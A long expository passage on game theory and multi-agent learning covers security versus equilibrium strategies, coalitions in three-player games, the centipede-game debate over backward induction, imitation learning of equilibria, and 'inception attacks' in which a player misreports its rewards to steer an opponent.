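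Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because every action is a best response to uniform play, so a uniform player gains nothing from an opponent's bad habits. In poker, many actions do worse than others against an equilibrium strategy, and when an opponent picks one of them, the equilibrium player wins more than the value of the game on average. Brown and Sandholm observed in 2019 that every superhuman program for a two-player zero-sum game had been built by trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than by searching for the opponent's weaknesses.

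### Chicken

Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can swerve or go straight. Ganzfried gives the game these rewards:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and one mixed equilibrium. If the other driver swerves with probability $q$, swerving earns $-(1-q)$ and going straight earns $q-10(1-q)$. These are equal when $q=0.9$, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves nine times in ten and earns −0.1 on average.

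Now suppose the other driver always goes straight. The driver who follows the mixed equilibrium loses 1 when swerving and 10 when going straight, for an average payoff of $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times(-10)=-1.9$.

The driver who always goes straight may be rational. Against someone who swerves nine times in ten, going straight earns −0.1 on average, the same as swerving. The mixed equilibrium makes each driver indifferent between the two actions, so neither has a reason to avoid the one that hurts the other driver. In a two-player zero-sum game, an indifferent opponent's choice makes no difference to the player, because actions that give the opponent the same payoff also give the player the same payoff.

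| Strategy | Reward if the other driver plays the matching equilibrium | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve with probability 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Always go straight | 1 | −10 |
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 |

In Chicken, always swerving is the security strategy, meaning it has the best worst-case payoff, and it is also part of a pure equilibrium. So an equilibrium strategy can be as safe as any other, but not because it is part of an equilibrium.

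A player's equilibrium payoff is never below the security level, because the player could otherwise gain by switching to the security strategy. But that payoff depends on what the other player does. The same is true of the victim in the original table, who earns 1 from D in equilibrium but nothing if the attacker plays R.

Ganzfried stresses that opponents can depart from the expected equilibrium without being stupid or crazy. They may assess the rewards differently, may have computed only an approximate equilibrium, or may be following another equilibrium of the same game. Ganzfried proposes safe equilibrium, a compromise between expecting the opponent to play a best response and expecting the worst.

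### A third player

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the rewards always add up to zero. Suppose each player picks 0 or 1. If all three pick the same number, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this game with payments half as large.

If the other two players toss fair coins, then whichever number a player picks, both match it a quarter of the time (reward 0), both pick the other number a quarter of the time (reward −2), and they split half the time (reward 1). The player's average reward is 0 either way, so it is an equilibrium for all three to toss coins.

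Suppose instead that the other two both pick 0 every time. The player who is still tossing a coin matches them half the time and loses 2 the other half, for an average of −1. The two who changed each average ½. Changing alone would not have hurt either of them, because a player who always picks 0 against two coin-tossers still averages 0. The coin-tosser loses just as much if the other two share this habit by chance as if they planned it.

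A more cautious strategy does not help. Whatever probabilities a player chooses, it picks one of the numbers at least half the time, and the other two players can both pick the opposite one. No strategy can therefore guarantee more than −1, which the coin toss does guarantee. The coin toss is thus both an equilibrium strategy and the security strategy, but its guarantee is well below the 0 that the player earns in equilibrium.

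With three players, the two-player proof fails because one opponent's mistake can benefit the other opponent. In equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but this does not limit how much two players can together take from the third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw such coalitions as the essential feature of three-player zero-sum games. Any two players can gain at the third's expense by combining, which leaves the problem of how they divide the gains when either could leave to join the third.

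Adding a dummy player, who has no choices and whose payoff offsets the other players' total, makes any two-player game zero-sum. Brown and Sandholm use this construction in discussing how hard equilibria are to compute, but it also shows why the zero-sum condition helps so little here. In Chicken, the dummy would collect 20 after a crash. The game is now zero-sum, but both drivers face the same risks as before.

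Ge and colleagues ask when a player in a symmetric game can be sure of an equal share, which is 0 if the rewards add up to zero. They show that it may be impossible even when all the opponents have to use the same strategy. In the odd-one-out game, a player who saw that strategy first could avoid losing on average by picking whichever number the opponents favoured, but a player who must commit first can guarantee only −1. The minimax equality therefore fails, and the player has to learn something about its opponents. Ge and colleagues prove that learning can secure approximately an equal share if the opponents use a common strategy and change it slowly enough.

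The experiments compare self-play with a no-regret learner that trains against the actual opponents. In the odd-one-out game, two fixed opponents picked 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51, so the best choice was always 1. Self-play from scratch, which takes no account of these opponents, settled on 0 in 52% of 100 runs. Self-play that began from a copy of their strategy still settled on 0 in 48% of runs. The no-regret learner chose 1 every time.

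That choice was worth only about a hundredth of a point per game. The difference was much larger in a 30-player game that Ge and colleagues designed, where self-play lost 12.67 points per game and the no-regret learner won 1 point per game. These games are deliberately difficult for self-play, so they show that it can fail but not how often. The no-regret learner did not find a safe strategy either. If both opponents in the odd-one-out game switched to 0, a player who had settled on 1 would lose the maximum every time.

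Equilibrium methods have still done well in practice with more than two players. Pluribus computed its basic strategy by self-play, with no guarantee of approaching an equilibrium, and beat elite professionals at six-player poker. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) describes an agent that defeated a variety of realistic opponents by playing an exact equilibrium strategy. Opponents who make ordinary mistakes are evidently less dangerous than the worst case. Neither result limits what an opponent looking for a way to profit could do.

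### When players choose different equilibria

Besides the coin toss, the odd-one-out game has an equilibrium where everyone picks 0 and another where everyone picks 1. If one player follows the all-0 equilibrium while the other two follow the all-1 equilibrium, that player pays 2, even though all three are rational and playing equilibrium strategies.

Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. If player 1 takes $x^*$ from one equilibrium and player 2 takes $y'$ from another, $x^*$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$ and $y'$ holds player 1 to at most $v$. Player 1's reward is therefore $v$. Neither player can improve on this result alone, so $(x^*, y')$ is also an equilibrium.

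In Chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and lose 10. This can happen even when both drivers are rational and each knows the other is, as with Ann and Bob at (x, c).

Some games have infinitely many equilibria. In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm use as an example, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, and every rotation of that arrangement is also an equilibrium. Players who compute an equilibrium independently are unlikely to pick the same rotation. When Facebook AI presented Pluribus, it used this game to illustrate that a player can lose with an exact equilibrium strategy.

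Players can lose the benefit of equilibrium play if they choose different equilibria. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, give a two-player game in which each player can guarantee a payoff of 2. The game has two equilibria, with payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5). If each player tosses a coin to choose between them, they choose different equilibria half the time and both get 0. Each then averages 1.75, less than the guaranteed 2. Security strategies avoid this problem because each one guarantees its player the security level whatever the other player does.

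### What it costs to play safe

Security strategies depend on nobody else, and a player needs to know only its own rewards to find one. It would be simplest to use them in every game. Hargreaves Heap and Seven examine what this would cost. They are interested in zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's gain must be another's loss, and they suppose that someone who holds it plays a security strategy even in positive-sum games, where everyone can gain together. One of the games they use shows how this can go wrong:

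| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| B | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |

T strictly dominates B, so a rational row player never plays B. A column player who counts on this plays L, and both earn 5. A column player who assumes nothing about the row player plays R, which guarantees 3, because L could earn as little as 1. Both players then earn 3, so each loses 2 because the column player guarded against a move the row player could make only by mistake. To avoid this loss, the column player needed to know only the row player's rewards and that the row player is rational.

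Playing the security strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff, can also leave players worse off in the stag hunt. In one version, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. A hunter who hunts stag alone earns 1, so the security strategy is to hunt hare. If both hunters follow it, they earn half of what they would have earned by hunting stag together.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven checked how common such losses are in pure strategies, using all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which two players have three actions each and rank the nine outcomes without ties. Of the 56,000 games with at least one pure equilibrium, 54.25% had an equilibrium better for both players than the outcome when both play security strategies. Only 1.83% had a security outcome better for both players than every equilibrium.

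The first figure depends on the assumption that players find the good equilibrium when there are several, which favors equilibrium play. A third of the 60,480 games have exactly one pure equilibrium. In 72.72% of those games, two cautious players reach that equilibrium. The equilibrium is better for both players than playing safe in 23.42% of them and worse for both in 3.86%. Because the games specify only how each player ranks the outcomes, these percentages don't measure how much the players lose.

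Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that always playing safe is not generally damaging, and in some of their examples it helps. In one, two players each divide a stock of resources between weapons and production, then receive a share of the total output equal to their share of the weapons. In equilibrium, both put half their stock into weapons and receive output worth half a stock. A cautious player prepares for an opponent who puts everything into weapons. That opponent would produce nothing, leaving only the cautious player's output to divide, so the safest choice is to put only about 41% into weapons. Two cautious players each receive about 59% of a stock. A cautious player whose opponent best-responds to it still gets 49.6% of a stock, almost as much as in equilibrium.

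In other games, the security strategy guarantees as much as the equilibrium strategy earns in equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss an example from the economist John Harsanyi in which a player's equilibrium strategy earns 1.5 on average but only 0.4 if the opponent switches to a particular action, while the security strategy guarantees 1.5. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote of such cases that it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Ganzfried gives a larger example in which a defender guards one of three targets. The defender's equilibrium strategy earns about −0.96 in equilibrium and −3.06 in the worst case, while the security strategy guarantees −0.96.

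How much a player gives up by playing safe also depends on parts of the rewards that don't affect anyone's incentives. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, for any equilibrium of a two-player game, the rewards can be adjusted so that all best responses stay the same and a security strategy guarantees a player's expected equilibrium reward. The adjustment adds an amount to each player's reward that depends only on the other player's action. In Chicken, for example, each driver could lose 0.1 whenever the other swerves and gain 0.9 whenever the other goes straight. Neither driver's choice affects its own adjustment, so in the mixed equilibrium the drivers still swerve nine times in ten and still expect −0.1. But always swerving now guarantees a driver −0.1 instead of −1.

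## What follows a move that no rational player would make

In Chicken, a driver learns only after the game is over that the other driver was irrational. When players take turns, or pass through a series of states, they can see an irrational move in time to respond to it. This complicates the common-rationality assumption, because to work out which moves are rational, players have to consider what would happen after every possible move, including moves that the assumption rules out.

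### The centipede game

Economists usually discuss the problem with a game that Robert Rosenthal published in the early 1980s. Ann and Bob take turns, and whoever is to move can stop the game or continue it. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives rewards that, in a three-move version, look like this:

| Move | Player | Ann's and Bob's rewards if the player stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2, 1 |
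| 2 | Bob | 1, 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4, 3 |

If nobody stops, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 6.

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At the third move Ann earns 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she stops. Bob therefore earns 4 by stopping at the second move and 3 by continuing, so he stops too. At the first move Ann then earns 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing, so she stops at once, although both players would have earned more by going on to the third move. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning they are in equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, even points that play never reaches. Markov perfect equilibrium applies the same idea to Markov games.

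As in iterated elimination, each step requires one more level of knowledge. The third move requires only that Ann is rational. Bob's choice requires that he knows this, and Ann's first choice requires that she knows he is rational and knows that he knows she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a problem arises when Bob also knows everything that Ann knows. He can then work out that she will stop at the first move, so if she continues, something he was sure of is false.

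Pacuit and Roy give two possible explanations for Ann's choice to continue in their lecture slides. She may have made a mistake, or she may be rational but doubt that Bob is both rational and expecting her to stop at the third move. Bob's best reply depends on which explanation is right. If Ann is rational, she will stop at the third move and leave him with 3, so he should stop now and take 4. If she is prone to mistakes, she may continue again and leave him with 6. If she does so with probability $p$, continuing earns Bob $3+3p$ on average, which is more than 4 when $p$ is above 1/3.

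Ann can anticipate this. Continuing earns her 1 if Bob stops and 4 if he continues, so continuing is worthwhile if she thinks he will continue with probability above 1/3. A rational player can gain from a move that looks irrational, as long as the other player is likely enough to think it was a mistake. But if rational players make such moves, Bob has less reason to think Ann's was a mistake.

### Aumann's theorem and its critics

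In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, Aumann (1995) nevertheless proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. The theorem covers games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move.

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out a model in which players know their own strategies but may not know which of several possible states is the true one. Each state fixes a complete strategy for every player, including moves at points that play will not reach. Players are substantively rational if, at each of their decision points, reached or not, they know of no other strategy that would earn them more from there on.

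Under that definition, wherever rationality is common knowledge, Ann's strategy is to stop at the third move. Bob knows this, so his strategy must be to stop at the second, and Ann knows that, so she stops at the first. Bob never has to explain why Ann didn't stop at the first move, because his plan for the second move only has to be rational given what he knows before the game, when he is sure he will not get to move.

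Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that any model of a player has to cover irrational behaviour too, because a rational player stays on the expected path only after considering what would happen off it. If Ann left that path by continuing, Bob would have evidence that she was irrational, and he would be foolish to ignore it. Aumann had insisted that his theorem had no bearing on what players would do off the path. Binmore replies that the theorem then cannot establish that staying on the path is rational.

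Binmore prefers a different equilibrium, in which Ann stops at once but Bob would continue with probability 1/3. Continuing is then worth $\frac{2}{3}\times 1+\frac{1}{3}\times 4=2$ to Ann, the same as stopping, so it would be just as rational for her to continue. Binmore later softened his position, and *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) argues that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

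Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, starts from the premise that whether a choice is rational depends on both what a player believes and how the player would revise those beliefs after a surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a game that Joseph Halpern devised to show what follows from this premise. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and at each move the player can stop or continue. Suppose that both players get the same reward: 2 if Ann stops at the first move, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at the third move, and 3 if nobody stops. Under backward induction, both players continue at every move.

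Now suppose that Ann plans to stop at once and that Bob knows it. If she continued, he would no longer be sure what she would do at the third move. He might get 0 by continuing, so he would stop and take 1. Ann knows this, so she stops and takes 2. Each player is rational at every point given what they would know if they reached it, and this is common knowledge, yet neither gets the 3 that both wanted. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern traces the disagreement between Aumann and Stalnaker to the phrase "if the player were to reach" a point. Aumann judges the player's choice there by what the player actually knows, while Stalnaker judges it by what the player would know after the unexpected move.

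Other critics argue that common knowledge of rationality cannot survive the surprise at all. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, compare several of their arguments. Philip Reny requires rationality to be common certainty at every relevant decision point, and proves that this is impossible in all but a rare class of games. Kaushik Basu starts from four premises:

- rational players maximise their reward at every move;
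- they stay certain that the others are rational until they see a move that belongs to no rational strategy;
- after such a move, they rule out nothing that the irrational player might do;
- a theory of rational play must allow any course of action that could earn as much as the one it recommends.

In the centipede game, these premises contradict each other. Suppose that, under the theory, Ann's only rational first move is to stop. If she continues, Bob must consider her irrational, so he may continue too, hoping that she will continue again. Ann could then earn 4 instead of 2, so the theory must allow her to continue. But then Bob has no reason to consider her irrational. He expects her to stop at the third move, so he stops at the second, and she gets only 1.

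Elchanan Ben-Porath makes a weaker assumption, that rationality is common certainty when the game begins. The players may use any strategy that survives one round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated elimination of strictly dominated ones. (One strategy weakly dominates another if it never earns less and sometimes earns more.) In the centipede game, this eliminates only Ann's plan to continue twice. She may continue once because she expects Bob to continue. Bob may continue because he was certain that she would stop, and now that she hasn't, he may believe anything about her, including that she will continue again. She then stops, and they end up with 4 and 3.

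In 1998, Aumann replied to the critics with a proof that does not refer to points that play never reaches. It assumes that, at the start of the game, it is common knowledge that players will choose rationally whenever they actually get to move. If play could reach the third move, Ann would stop there, and Bob, knowing this, would already have stopped at the second. So play never gets past the second move. Ann knows this, so she stops at the first. The proof works for the centipede game, but Aumann notes that the same assumption does not lead to backward induction in general.

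Much of the dispute depends on whether Bob can be wrong. In Aumann's model, whatever a player knows is true, so if Bob knows that Ann will stop, she stops. Ben-Porath uses certainty, the weaker kind of knowledge that Aumann and Brandenburger used, and a player can be certain of something false. Certainty is the relevant notion for a learning algorithm, because its model of an opponent may assign high probability to a wrong prediction.

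Dekel and Gul point out that the results in favour of backward induction all ignore the past. They connect this with Reinhard Selten's suggestion that players treat a deviation as a slip that is unlikely to happen again. This suggestion is easier to accept after one odd move than after ten. *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998), which defends backward induction for some games, describes the standard objection that players must remain confident in an opponent's future rationality after any amount of irrational play.

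Minimax-Q and Nash-Q calculate the value of each state as if play from there on will follow their solution, however the players got there. Their policies depend only on the current state, so unless that state includes a record of earlier moves, they respond the same way to an opponent who has blundered ten times as to one who has played perfectly.

### A mistake in a zero-sum game

In two-player zero-sum games, a player can safely ignore the past if its equilibrium strategy is exact, because the minimax guarantee holds even against opponents who make irrational moves. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game to show how the guarantee works and how a learner can lose it.

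Play begins in $s_1$, where player 2 alone decides where to go next. In $s_2$ nobody wins anything. In $s_3$ the players show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if they match, with a bonus $\Delta$ when both show heads. With $\Delta=\tfrac12$, player 1's rewards in $s_3$ are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1½ | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 |

Player 1's equilibrium strategy in $s_3$ is to show heads with probability 4/9, which earns 1/9 on average whichever side player 2 shows. In general, the value of $s_3$ is $\Delta/(4+\Delta)$. This is above zero, so a rational player 2 goes to $s_2$ and the value of the whole game is 0.

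If player 2 goes to $s_3$ anyway, player 1 can use this mixture without working out why, as Bob had to.

An equilibrium strategy for the whole game need not punish the mistake, however. If player 1 shows heads with probability $p$ in $s_3$, a best-responding opponent holds its reward to

$$\min\{(2+\Delta)p-1,\; 1-2p\}.$$

This is at least 0 whenever $p$ is between $1/(2+\Delta)$ and $1/2$, or between 0.4 and 0.5 in the example. For any such $p$, player 2 gains nothing by visiting $s_3$, so that $p$ is part of an equilibrium of the whole game. If player 1 uses a fair coin, it still guarantees itself 0, but player 2 can avoid a loss by always showing tails. Player 1 has to use $p = 4/9$ only if the equilibrium must be Markov perfect.

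Outside that range, player 2 does better by making the irrational move. For example, if player 1 shows heads 70% of the time, player 2 can go to $s_3$, show tails and win 0.4 on average.

### Copying players who never make the mistake

A learner trained on good examples could easily end up outside the range. Freihaut and colleagues study imitation learning, where the learner sees recorded states and the actions that expert players chose in them, but no rewards. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, copies how often the expert chose each action in each state. The experts here play an equilibrium, so player 2 always goes to $s_2$ and the records contain nothing about $s_3$. The copy may match the expert perfectly in every recorded state and still act arbitrarily in $s_3$. Attackers find similar gaps in programs trained by self-play.

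Freihaut and colleagues measure how badly a copied pair of policies can fail by its Nash gap, which is another name for the total deviation gain. Whether the gap can be small depends on which states the data cover. Let $\rho_h(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ in the data at step $h$, and let $d_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be the probability that the players reach it when they use policies $\mu$ and $\nu$. With $\mu^E$ and $\nu^E$ as the experts' policies, the coverage coefficient for any pair $(\mu,\nu)$ is

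$$\mathcal{C}(\mu,\nu)=\max\left\{\max_{\nu^*\in \mathrm{br}(\mu)}\max_{h,s}\frac{d_h^{\mu^E,\nu^*}(s)}{\rho_h(s)},\;\; \max_{\mu^*\in \mathrm{br}(\nu)}\max_{h,s}\frac{d_h^{\mu^*,\nu^E}(s)}{\rho_h(s)}\right\},$$

where $\mathrm{br}$ stands for the set of best responses. One player follows the expert while the other deviates, and the coefficient is large if the deviator often reaches a state that is rare in the data.

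Two versions of this number matter. $\mathcal{C}(\mu^E,\nu^E)$ considers only deviations that are best responses to the experts, which Freihaut and colleagues call rational. $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ is the largest value over all pairs of policies, so it also includes deviations that are worthwhile only against a flawed opponent. In the three-state game, an expert who shows heads four times in nine gives player 2 no reason to visit $s_3$. Data from equilibrium play alone therefore contains no visits to $s_3$, so $\mathcal{C}(\mu^E,\nu^E)$ is 1 and $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ is infinite. If one record in a hundred at that step came from $s_3$, $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ would be 100.

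Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that no algorithm can learn from fixed data if $\mathcal{C}(\mu^E,\nu^E)$ is infinite, and that behaviour cloning succeeds with on the order of $\mathcal{C}_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. It left open whether some cleverer method could manage when only $\mathcal{C}(\mu^E,\nu^E)$ is finite. Freihaut and colleagues answer no. For any algorithm that learns from fixed data, there is a game in which bringing the expected Nash gap down to order $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of

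$$\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Behaviour cloning already has the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$.

The proof uses two versions of the three-state game, with bonuses of $2\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The expert's probability of heads in $s_3$ is about $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}$ in the first and $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{8}$ in the second. Telling apart two coins whose probabilities of heads differ by $\varepsilon/8$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, and only one in every $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ records shows a toss.

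If $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ is infinite, no record does, and more data of the same kind cannot help. Freihaut and colleagues repeat the coin game for the $H-1$ steps that remain after $s_1$ and set $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$. In at least one of the two versions, each player then loses at least 1/120 per step on average, so the expected Nash gap is at least

$$\frac{H-1}{60}.$$

In a game of 61 steps, the gap is at least 1. The gap grows in proportion to the length of the game, and the constant of proportionality is small because the two versions are so similar.

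The proof has a weakness, because it measures these losses inside $s_3$, against the value of that state. Measured from $s_1$, an imitator who happened to toss a fair coin in $s_3$ would lose nothing in either version. Changing the game so that player 1 earns slightly less in $s_2$ than the value of $s_3$ fixes this. Player 2 still has a reason to avoid $s_3$, but almost any error the imitator makes there lets player 2 profit by entering it. A bound of the same kind then holds from the start of play, with a smaller constant.

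### Asking the expert

The difficulty disappears if the learner can put the expert in an unfamiliar state and watch. In the three-state game, the learner would take over player 2, go to $s_3$ on purpose and record what the expert does as player 1.

Freihaut and colleagues' algorithm, MAIL-WARM, does this systematically. One expert keeps playing while the learner controls the other player. For every state and step, the learner trains policies rewarded only for reaching that state at that step. It plays many games with policies drawn at random from this collection, records the expert's actions and clones them. It then repeats the process with the roles swapped. States the learner can hardly ever reach against the expert matter little, because a future opponent would hardly ever reach them either.

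With $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per player, MAIL-WARM needs on the order of $H^7S^3A^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, and this bound does not depend on either coverage coefficient. The bound for the previous algorithm of this type, MURMAIL, grew as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the error multiplied it by 256, compared with 4 for MAIL-WARM. No method can improve on $1/\varepsilon^2$, even if it can query an expert, because learning the coin's bias in a single state already takes that many tosses.

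The experiments closely match the theory. In the three-state game, behaviour cloning did worse as the data covered $s_3$ less, and it failed to learn when $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ was infinite, although $\mathcal{C}(\mu^E,\nu^E)$ stayed the same throughout. Freihaut and colleagues also tested a 72-state game in which two players race to a goal on a three-by-three grid. More data did not reduce the Nash gap of behaviour cloning in this game. The gap was smaller when the expert data came from a mixture of several equilibria, which visits more states, but more data still did not reduce it. Both query-based algorithms kept improving, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

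These games are tiny, and $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ is hard to calculate even on the grid, so someone with a fixed set of records may not be able to tell whether cloning them is safe. Many applications have no expert to query. Where there is one, the copy also learns the expert's off-path habits. If the expert tosses a fair coin in $s_3$, the copy will too, and it will not punish player 2's mistake. Freihaut and colleagues extend the method to general-sum games with any number of players, but the zero-sum guarantee does not carry over.

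## Deceiving a player who expects rational opponents

In the three-state game, player 2 could profit because the learner had never seen $s_3$. An attacker can profit without such a gap by lying to the victim about the attacker's own rewards before play begins. The victim then reasons from the lie to a bad choice. McMahan and colleagues call this an inception attack, after the idea of planting a thought in someone's mind. An attacker who falsifies training data can change the victim's view of the victim's own rewards, but here the victim knows those correctly. McMahan and colleagues argue that this makes the attack possible more often, because players tend to know their own preferences but have to learn an opponent's from outside sources. Their paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

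### What the victim believes

The attacker knows both reward functions, $R_1$ for the victim and $R_2$ for itself. The victim knows $R_1$ and has a report, $R_2^\dagger$, of the attacker's rewards. From the report it derives a belief set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every attacker policy that it considers possible. It then chooses a policy with the best worst case over that set:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\;\min_{\pi_2\in\mathcal{P}}\; V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

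A naive victim has a single policy in its belief set. A secure victim ignores the report and includes every policy, so it plays its security strategy. A victim who assumes rationality includes the attacker's policy from every solution of the reported game.

The attacker knows the belief set, so it can work out $\Pi_1^*$, the set of policies that solve the victim's problem. It then solves a similar problem of its own:

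$$\max_{\pi_2}\;\min_{\pi_1\in\Pi_1^*}\; V_2(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The best inception attack is the report that maximizes this value. The value is guaranteed against every policy that a victim with these beliefs could rationally choose. A security strategy gives a broader guarantee, which also holds if the victim chooses a policy by mistake.

To compute attacks, McMahan and colleagues add an assumption they call Common Rationality. If the reported rewards make some policy $\pi_2^\dagger$ strictly dominant for the attacker in every state and at every step, by a margin of at least $\iota$, the victim believes that the attacker will play that policy, so $\mathcal{P}=\{\pi_2^\dagger\}$.

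This deception requires much less than common knowledge of rationality. The victim only has to believe that the report is accurate and that the attacker is rational, which is the level of knowledge that let Ann rule out r. Doubts about the higher levels therefore don't protect the victim. The attacker needs one more level, because it has to know that the victim believes both.

### An illustration

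The following invented game keeps the victim's rewards from the earlier table but heavily penalizes the attacker if it plays L and the victim responds with D.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, −10 | 0, 0 |

If both players know the true rewards, the only equilibrium is mixed. The victim plays U two thirds of the time and the attacker plays L half the time. On average, the victim earns ½ and the attacker earns 0. The attacker could also guarantee 0 by always playing R.

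Now the attacker spreads a report that it earns 1 whenever it plays R and nothing whenever it plays L. Under those rewards R is dominant, so the victim expects R and plays U. The attacker plays L instead and earns 5, while the victim earns 0.

A victim who disregards the report can guarantee itself ½ by tossing its coin, as before. This is safer than its equilibrium strategy, which earns only ⅓ if the attacker plays L. The coin toss also removes the attacker's profit, because L would earn the attacker $\tfrac12\times5-\tfrac12\times10=-2\tfrac12$, and its better choice, R, earns 0.

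The coin also protects the victim against other attackers, because the victim's payoff of ½ depends only on its own rewards. But the attacker's profit disappears only if the attacker loses more than 5 at (D, L). In the earlier table, the attacker loses nothing at (D, L) and still earns 2½ against the coin.

McMahan and colleagues use that earlier table for their example. In their false report, the attacker's payoffs are $5+\epsilon$ at (U, R) and $\epsilon$ at (D, R), so R appears to beat L by $\epsilon$ in both rows. The lie earns the attacker 5 instead of 0. This comparison holds even though the true game has additional equilibria. A victim who heard the truth would consider possible every mixture that plays L at least half the time, so any strategy that plays U at most half the time would maximize the victim's worst-case payoff. Always playing D is one such strategy, so the attacker could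 still count on no more than 0.

### Computing the best lie

The attacker has infinitely many false reports to choose from, and evaluating each one means solving a nested optimisation problem. Under Common Rationality, if a report makes some policy dominant, the victim's response depends only on that policy, so any other report with the same dominant policy would work equally well. The attacker can therefore search over policies instead of rewards. Strictly dominant policies never randomise, so there are only finitely many to check.

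Every policy on the list has a report to match. In a game of $H$ steps, the attacker can claim to earn

$$R^\dagger_{2,h}(s,a)=\iota\,\frac{(H-h+1)(H-h+2)}{2}$$

at step $h$ whenever it takes the action that $\pi_2^\dagger$ prescribes, and nothing otherwise. In a three-step game, the claimed rewards are $6\iota$, $3\iota$ and $\iota$.

For a one-shot game, let $A$ be the victim's reward table and $B$ the attacker's true one. The attacker considers each of its actions $j$ in turn as the one to feign. It first finds $z^*$, the most that the victim can earn against $j$. It then looks for the mixed strategy $y$ that does best against the least convenient of the victim's best responses:

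$$\max_{y}\;\min_{x}\; x^\top B y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x^\top A e_j\ge z^*,$$

where $x$ is a mixed strategy for the victim and $e_j$ stands for playing $j$ with certainty. The inner minimum is a linear program, and every such minimum has an equivalent maximum, its dual. Substituting the dual leaves a single linear program:

$$\max_{y,\,w\ge0,\,\alpha}\; z^*w-\alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha+(By)_i-w\,(Ae_j)_i\ge0 \;\text{ for every victim action } i.$$

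In the illustration, feigning R gives $z^*=1$. In the solution, the attacker plays L, with $w=15$ and $\alpha=10$, for a value of 5. Feigning L would lead the victim to play D, and the attacker could then earn at most 0, so feigning R is better for the attacker.

The method also works for a victim with a larger belief set, if the set consists of all mixtures of a few policies. An attacker can sometimes achieve more by leaving the victim unsure. Suppose the victim in the illustration also had a cautious action that always gave a reward of 0.6. It would never take that action if it were sure of L or of R, so an attacker who wanted it to be cautious would have to report that L and R were equally good. McMahan and colleagues note that their algorithm extends to such reports.

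For Markov games, the algorithm uses backward induction. Starting from the last step, it considers each action the attacker could feign in each state, adds each player's expected future rewards to the immediate rewards, and solves the linear programs. For each state, it keeps the feigned action that gives the attacker the highest value. The number of programs grows in proportion to the number of states, steps and actions, so the running time is polynomial.

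McMahan and colleagues state that the result is the best attack of this kind, but in a game with more than one step it may not be. The lie about a later state affects what the victim expects to earn there, and therefore whether the victim goes there at all. The algorithm chooses the later lie without considering this. For example, let the victim begin by choosing whether to leave, which pays it 2 and the attacker nothing, or to enter a state with these rewards:

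| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| D | 3, 0 | 0, 4 |

If the attacker feigns R in this state, the victim plays U, and the attacker plays L and earns 5. If it feigns L, the victim plays D, and the attacker plays R and earns 4. The algorithm therefore feigns R. But the victim then expects to earn only 1 by entering, so it leaves, and the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker had feigned L, the victim would have expected 3 and entered, and the attacker would have earned 4.

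To avoid this, the algorithm would have to store several possible lies for each state, along with what the victim would expect under each. The one-shot method does not have this problem.

### A victim that makes mistakes

Suppose the victim in the first illustration believes the report but plays D by mistake with probability $\delta$. An attacker who plays L then earns

$$5(1-\delta)-10\,\delta=5-15\,\delta .$$

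| Probability of D | Attacker's reward from L | Attacker's reward from R | Victim's reward if the attacker plays L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 1 |

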